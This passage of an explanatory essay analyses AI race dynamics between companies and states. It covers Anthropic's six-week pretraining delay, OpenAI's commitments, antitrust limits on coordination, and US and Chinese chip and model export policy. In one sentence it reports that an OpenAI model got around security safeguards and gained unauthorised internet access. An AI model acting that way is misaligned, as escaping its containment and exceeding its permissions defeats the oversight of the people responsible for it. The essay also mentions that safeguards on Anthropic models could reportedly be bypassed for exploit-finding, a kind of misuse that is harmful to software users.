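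The model has two competitors, which Stafford and colleagues think of as states. Each gradually learns more about a technology and decides in every period whether to use it or wait. A competitor has the best chance of winning if it uses the most powerful version it can build, but this also carries the highest risk of a disaster that harms both. A competitor that knows more can build the same version more safely.

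A simplified calculation shows when a laggard will gamble. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it uses the technology now, it has some chance of winning, which is worth e more to it than losing, and a 10 per cent chance of disaster, which is 1 − e worse for it than losing.

| Laggard's position | Chance of winning if it gambles | Expected gain at enmity 0.2 | Expected gain at enmity 0.8 |
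|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly behind | 30% | −0.02 | +0.22 |
| Far behind | 2% | −0.076 | −0.004 |

A laggard gives up if it is far behind or feels little enmity, but takes the risk if it is close and desperate. If it caught up, it could use an equally powerful version with a lower risk of disaster, or wait and hope to win safely later. When enmity is high and the laggard is capable, the race is therefore safer with the competitors level than with one slightly ahead. A leader in that position might make the world safer by extending its lead a great deal, but not by extending it a little.

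Improving safety can also backfire. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with an enmity of 0.3, if the most powerful version the competitors can build has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, both hold off while one is ahead. If research brings the risk below about 17 per cent, both use it at once. A leader that gives away its safety research could then increase the total risk, unless the research makes the technology safe enough to offset the extra use.

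Some evidence suggests that people behave like the laggard in this model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants in a laboratory race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they had fallen behind. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so their decisions did not depend only on their appetite for risk. However, participants in an experiment risk far less than an AI company does, and they do not answer to a board or a regulator.

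*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a deal in which the leader shares some discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the prize for winning is large, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is moderate.

### Racing ahead, then waiting

A leader may also use up its lead by pausing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In one arrangement, the trailing company always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance beyond what current safety methods can handle, then stops until those methods or its competitor catches up. The companies can keep to this slower pace because each knows that breaking the arrangement may lead both to race again.

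*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that pacing is harder to sustain when companies' capabilities are hidden. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, a race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The results differ because the teams in that model compete only once. Secrecy may make a single race safer, but companies that compete repeatedly need to see each other's restraint in order to reward it.

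### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic paused in roughly this way in November 2026. Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

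At the same time, Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, the company paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and it had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research aimed at making later models more capable. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical staff moved from building more capable models to projects such as alignment.

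The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. The table gives the median estimates from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026).

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| A 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks before AI can do all AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
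| A 60 to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

The pretraining delay gains so little because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. The 14-day wait gains more because it applies again to each new AI model. That gain depends on Anthropic keeping up the wait for as long as AI is speeding up its own development, and the company has so far promised only an experiment.

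*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half its lead. But if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, Anthropic has probably lost less of its lead than that.

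The delay could still be worthwhile because of how the company uses it. In six weeks, a hundred people can do about 12 person-years of safety work. Better security would also make it harder for a competitor or a foreign government to steal the model and catch up immediately.

Anthropic's delay might have its largest effect on other companies. Johnson reads it as an attempt to nudge them towards a wider slowdown. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become compared with people. But Anthropic's delay did not cause OpenAI's caution. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

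OpenAI said that its pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that cautious companies need shared rules so that they are not left behind. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the company's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not.

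Competitors will follow Anthropic's example only if they believe its announcement. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it had. Anthropic has given staff from three outside organisations, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, much the same access to its models as its employees have. These staff could make such announcements more believable if they were free to report what they saw.

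Anthropic also had private reasons to act. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had made its stock market debut eleven days earlier, after raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record. A company with that much money can afford a delay, and a safety failure would cost its new shareholders a great deal. Amodei's essay also calls for laws requiring other companies to adopt several measures that Anthropic has already begun to follow. If Congress passed them, Anthropic's competitors would bear the same costs.

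Lifland's main objection is that a delay of weeks is far too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the lead any company has. Amodei considers a complete pause unworkable and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Another commenter gave a numerical version of this argument. If AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it first and only 60 per cent when someone else does, Anthropic makes the world less safe by stopping alone. But every company can make the same calculation about itself. If five companies each believe they are the safest, at least four are wrong, but all five will keep racing.

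### Have companies kept such promises?

A company can more easily promise to pay for everyone's safety before it has to spend the money. Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed earlier commitments that would have become expensive to keep.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause even if its competitors did not, arguing that no one would benefit if one company stopped while the others went ahead. It still promised to delay if it was leading the race and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant.

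This is close to the leader's rule in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The narrower promise may be more believable, because Anthropic would have less reason to break it. But Anthropic itself judges whether it is ahead and how large the risk is, and the policy no longer protects anyone when several companies are equally advanced. The November delay is consistent with the new version of the policy.

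**OpenAI's offer to help a competitor.** In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this is a promise to behave as if enmity were zero. Under the charter, however, OpenAI decides whether a competitor has good enough values and is close enough to AGI. It still competes with Anthropic, although leaders of both companies now say that superintelligence may be near.

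In 2019 OpenAI capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the non-profit that controlled the company. If a $10 million stake had become worth $3 billion, the investor would have received $1 billion and the non-profit $2 billion. In 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit about 26 per cent of the company. The non-profit now gains from any rise in the company's value, but it gave up its claim to nearly all the gains from an enormous success.

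Other proposals would share such a windfall more widely. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model to developers that commit to giving away a large part of any extremely large profits. Sharing the prize could reduce enmity by making losing less painful. If enmity fell from 1 to 0.6, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 could raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.5. But the other teams will mind losing less only if they expect the winner to pay. OpenAI's cap, the best-known promise of this kind, lasted six years and ended before the company had made a profit.

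### Could the companies share the cost?

Companies might pay jointly for a good that none of them would buy alone. In the example at the start of this section, two companies that each receive a tenth of the value would still lose by buying the good jointly. Three would gain about 4 each by buying 3.2 units, so the k-group has three members. They would first have to agree to do so, and American law makes agreements between competitors risky.

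Antitrust law generally lets a company slow down on its own but may forbid it from agreeing with its competitors to slow down together. An agreement to delay dangerous models can look like a cartel's agreement to restrict output. It could be both, since a slowdown might protect the public and also save the companies money on computing while customers wait longer for better products.

The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that public support for slowing AI development by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the detailed discussions that a real agreement would need, such as those about how long each company would wait and how the others would check that it was waiting.

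Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it easier for companies to exchange test results or report incidents to one another. An agreement to delay training would be harder to defend because it directly limits what the companies sell.

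The legal risk is greatest when a few leading companies agree to split the cost. It is lower for measures that a company can take alone, such as Anthropic's delay, and for rules that a government imposes on every company.

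## Would a leading AI state underwrite safety or use its lead for advantage?

A state keeps far more of the benefit of AI safety than a company does. In the earlier example, a $30 billion measure that made a catastrophe one percentage point less likely was worth $500 billion to the world but only $10 billion to the company's owners. If the United States would suffer a quarter of the damage, in line with its share of world output, the measure is worth $125 billion to it, so by Olson's test it should pay the full $30 billion itself.

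A government also has tools that no company has. It can raise the money through taxes, and it can impose the same rules on every developer in the country, so that none loses customers at home by being careful. If it controls the best chips and models, it can share them on condition that other governments adopt safety rules.

The calculation changes if making AI safer reduces the state's lead. Suppose a slowdown would also make the catastrophe one percentage point less likely, but would make a rival two points more likely to build the most powerful AI first. If the government considers a rival's winning as bad as losing $10 trillion, the slowdown has an expected cost of $200 billion and an expected benefit of only $125 billion. If it puts the loss at $5 trillion, the expected cost falls to $100 billion and the slowdown is worthwhile. A government that fears its rival may therefore fund safety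 research generously and still refuse to slow down.

### Rewards for joining, costs for staying out

In October 2024 Amodei proposed that democracies form an "entente" to lead the world in AI. They would use their control of the supply chain to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer countries that supported them a share of AI's benefits (the "carrot"). His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes that members share chips and chip-making equipment and jointly deny them to adversaries. Members would also adopt compatible rules on the main AI risks, defend one another, and reject AI-powered repression. He hopes the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of staying out would eventually lead every country to join.

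Such a coalition would supply a club good, with safety rules among the conditions of membership. The Montreal Protocol's trade sanctions worked similarly. A government that cares little about AI accidents might still adopt the rules to get the chips. But China, the country most able to build dangerous systems outside the coalition, would start as the adversary the members were trying to hold back. It would therefore have little reason to show restraint, which is a weakest-link good.

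In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the plan is against American security interests, whatever one's politics, because nobody knows how to control AGI and a race to build it would endanger the winner too. A critic in the left-wing magazine *Current Affairs* worries more about who the winner would be, objecting to giving the American military so much power and to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies.

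Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the United States a more commanding role in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thinks a two-year lead would leave time to slow down at dangerous moments, perhaps by six months, while a two-month lead would leave none. Models of AI races only partly support this, since a lead can also push a desperate laggard to gamble. In his plan, the United States would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and an American promise not to interfere in its affairs.

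The philosopher Nick Bostrom's approach relies less on threats. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies develop AGI under a government's safety rules while investors around the world own shares in them. Foreign governments could buy shares too. According to *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, he expects this model to be robust because it relies on property rights, which people have tested for far longer than any new treaty. He describes the model as close to the status quo and says he is offering it for comparison rather than out of strong conviction.

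A rival state that owned 2 per cent of a $10 trillion company would put its own $200 billion stake at risk by sabotaging the company, and would collect some of the gains without having to win the race. But its investment would be safe only as long as the host government did not seize the profits or cut off foreign customers.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a single international project with a monopoly on AGI, which would give other countries a say as well as a dividend. The project is designed to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. It is modelled on Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded in 1964, in which the United States began with 61 per cent of the ownership. A leading state that accepted such a project would be limiting its own power, as Ikenberry thought dominant states sometimes do, and it would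 have to do so while it was still ahead.

### Promises that nobody could enforce

Aschenbrenner's deal is hard to believe because the United States would offer it just as China was losing the power to enforce it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an extreme case, in which the first project to build superintelligence might disarm every other military power without bloodshed. Other countries would then have power only if the project chose to give it back.

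Suppose the deal is worth 50 to China if the United States keeps its word and nothing if it does not, while sabotaging American data centres or continuing to race is worth 30. China should accept only if it thinks the United States is at least 60 per cent likely to keep its word. As the American lead grows, China's alternatives get worse, but the United States also has less to fear from breaking its promise. Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives to strike first, before anyone's lead becomes irreversible.

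The United States made a comparable offer in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all potentially dangerous atomic activity. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It abstained when the commission approved the plan that December and tested its own bomb in 1949.

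The plan would have supplied a collective good, but its sequence of steps put most of the risk on the weaker side. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States still had its bombs and knew how to make more.

Aschenbrenner points to a later success, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. But the United States and the Soviet Union drafted that treaty together in the 1960s, when both had large arsenals. It is better evidence that two rivals can agree on terms for other countries than that a lone leader can get its rival to accept terms.

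### What the United States pays for

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) calls for the United States to win a race for "global dominance" in AI. Its international section aims to turn the American advantage into a lasting alliance while preventing adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation and investment. The plan would deal with these free-riders by shutting them out rather than making them contribute.

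The plan does include some safety work. By a rough count, seven of its 30 headings cover research, testing or defences that could also protect people abroad, such as better control of AI systems and biosecurity. But the government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is small. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in the 2026 budget, while Britain started its equivalent with £100 million. Ten million dollars is a tiny fraction of any plausible estimate of what the United States would lose in a catastrophe, and spending more on testing would not reduce its lead.

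The administration has also opposed giving international bodies much authority over AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against the appointment of a UN scientific panel on AI. The Action Plan has a heading on countering Chinese influence in such bodies. MeriTalk reports that the plan instead recommends an "AI global alliance" to keep sensitive technology away from adversaries.

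### A menu of American AI

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote complete packages of American chips, data systems, models, security and applications abroad. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) lists the aims as stronger ties with allies, "continued technological dominance", and less dependence on adversaries' AI. The government can support the exporters with loans, guarantees, investments and political risk insurance.

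The entry conditions are mostly about nationality. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value comes from the United States. Americans must normally own at least 51 per cent of the company that owns the model. No firm from a "country of concern", such as China, may take part, even as a subcontractor. Applicants must describe their privacy and cybersecurity measures, but the conditions do not require tests of whether a model deceives its users or could help someone make a weapon.

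Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). In November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 consortia. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American diplomats will offer them to foreign buyers from a "menu", and that they will get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.

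A government that badly wants these packages might accept safety tests and incident reporting as a condition of sale. A dominant state looks like a promising supplier of safety because it can offer this trade, but the United States has so far used the programme's bargaining power to win customers from China instead. The programme may not influence those customers much either. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to treat the programme as economic statecraft, not as a way of approving deals that companies would have made anyway. The United States gains little influence from supporting such deals.

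The administration has also formed Pax Silica, a group of partner countries built around the AI supply chain. The group grew in June (Combs, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). In August the State Department began a scheme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026). Pax Silica resembles the trading half of Amodei's coalition, but it includes the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy.

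### A quarter of the price

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. It later agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there if the government received 25 per cent of the sales. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but a chip from a Taiwanese factory becomes an import if it stops in the United States on the way to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips took this detour so that the government could collect its share as a tariff.

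If a chip sold for $30,000, the government would collect $7,500. On 100,000 chips that would be $750 million, or 75 times the testing centre's budget. The charge does almost nothing for safety, because any danger from H200s in China would remain after the US Treasury was paid, except to the extent that the charge discouraged a few purchases. And if the chips are not dangerous, security is a poor reason to restrict them.

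The charge raised little money. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that exports of H200 chips to China had been minimal, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

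China was limiting the imports too. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first deliveries in August. American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but China required most of the chips to stay outside the mainland. Chinese chipmakers had taken over much of the home market. As in the models of economic coercion, a country that expects a supplier to use its power has reason to pay for an alternative.

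The United States tightened its policy on 16 November with a rule that aims to stop companies based in China and other countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips in overseas data centres. Johnson reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) that the rule also requires new licences for sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on. Singapore's membership of Pax Silica did not exempt it. On 17 November Nvidia said it would stop selling H200s to China, although it still had American approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

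Denying chips to a rival could supply a collective good if it keeps dangerous systems from spreading. The denial also protects the American lead, whether or not it makes anyone safer. A government would write much the same rule for either purpose.

### Shutting foreigners out of a model

In June 2026 the US government extended export controls from chips to AI models. It did so the day after Amodei published his essay calling for a coalition of democracies, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the licence requirement applied to every country, including allies, and even to Anthropic's foreign employees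 in the United States.

An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards on the models and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Withdrawing a tool that attackers could misuse protects people everywhere, including those who lose access to it. Access to the models was restored more selectively. On 26 June the government exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence for Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it could supply American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners. Foreign hospitals and power companies had to wait, even though they might face the same attackers.

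The government lifted the controls at the end of June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). Serving one country's interests is a narrower goal than what researchers mean by alignment.

The order's legal basis is uncertain. The Commerce Department had previously advised companies that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to bring such use under export law. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order's text. Countries considering buying American AI now know that Washington can cut off their models overnight, as do the foreign investors on whom Bostrom's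 model would depend.

### China's offer

China presents itself as the more generous supplier. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, announced a global plan for AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. The plan supports a central role for the UN and promises to help poorer countries build AI capacity. Later that year President Xi Jinping said the new body could help make AI a public good for the international community. An organisation open to every country could supply common safety standards, and China would also gain influence over them as host, much as the United States gained influence at the IMF.

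Chinese companies also publish the best open-weight models. Once a Brazilian university has downloaded one, no government can take it away, so these models are closer to a collective good than anything the United States offers. They also create a collective risk, because criminals can remove the safeguards from their own copies. The companies have private motives too, since free models win users from American competitors.

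China moved towards tighter control in October 2026, when AsiaOne reported that its commerce ministry had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces, a type of use that the American order in June had restricted. Technology that developers have already released openly is exempt, and future open-source exports would get simpler licences. According to ChinaTalk, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

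The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. A licence could keep a dangerous model from spreading, but it would also let China choose which countries get its best technology. China's relative openness is weak evidence of how it would behave if it took the lead, because a country that is behind gains users and goodwill by giving its models away and has less of an advantage to protect.

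The table sorts the American and Chinese measures. Extraction means taking a payment or concession without supplying a collective good in return.

| Measure | Closest category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| American safety research and testing | Collective good, once published | Any developer can use the results |
| American export programme and Pax Silica | Club goods | The United States chooses the sellers and partners |
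| American chip restrictions | Possibly a collective good | They may slow the spread of dangerous systems, but they also protect the American lead |
| 25 per cent charge on H200 sales | Extraction | The payment buys almost no safety |
| American order on Anthropic's models | Collective good, then a club good | The shutdown protected everyone, but selected American organisations got access first |
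| Chinese open-weight models | Collective good and collective risk | Nobody can withdraw or correct the copies |
| China's proposed world AI body | Collective good if its standards are open to all | China would gain influence as host |
| China's draft export controls | Club good | Licences would decide who gets restricted technology |

Most of the American measures supply club goods or deny something to a rival. A club can still make outsiders safer if its members have to follow safety rules, so the entry conditions matter more than the exclusion.

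### When the state and a company disagree

A government depends on companies to build safe models, and the two do not always want the same thing. Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can bar its products from government contracts.

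In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

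Anthropic's restrictions would mainly have protected people who were not its customers, while the company bore the cost in lost business. The designation raises that cost and gives other companies reason to attach fewer conditions to their own sales. The government's worry is also reasonable, since an army cannot easily rely on a tool whose maker might change it during a war, and voters cannot remove a company's managers. But by the same argument, foreign governments have even more reason to worry, because a French ministry that uses an American model has to trust both the company and the government that can give the company orders.

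In the June dispute, the government was more cautious than Anthropic, because it restricted models the company had been selling worldwide. Companies also disagree with one another. Amodei wants tighter chip controls, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors as well as China's government. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, said that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the country. Each man could present a policy that suited his company as the national interest.

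Amodei proposes a law that would let the government block a model only if independent tests found an unacceptable risk in one of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The law would also include safeguards against political favouritism. The government could stop a dangerous model at home, but a company's refusal to help with surveillance would not be grounds under the law for blocking its model.
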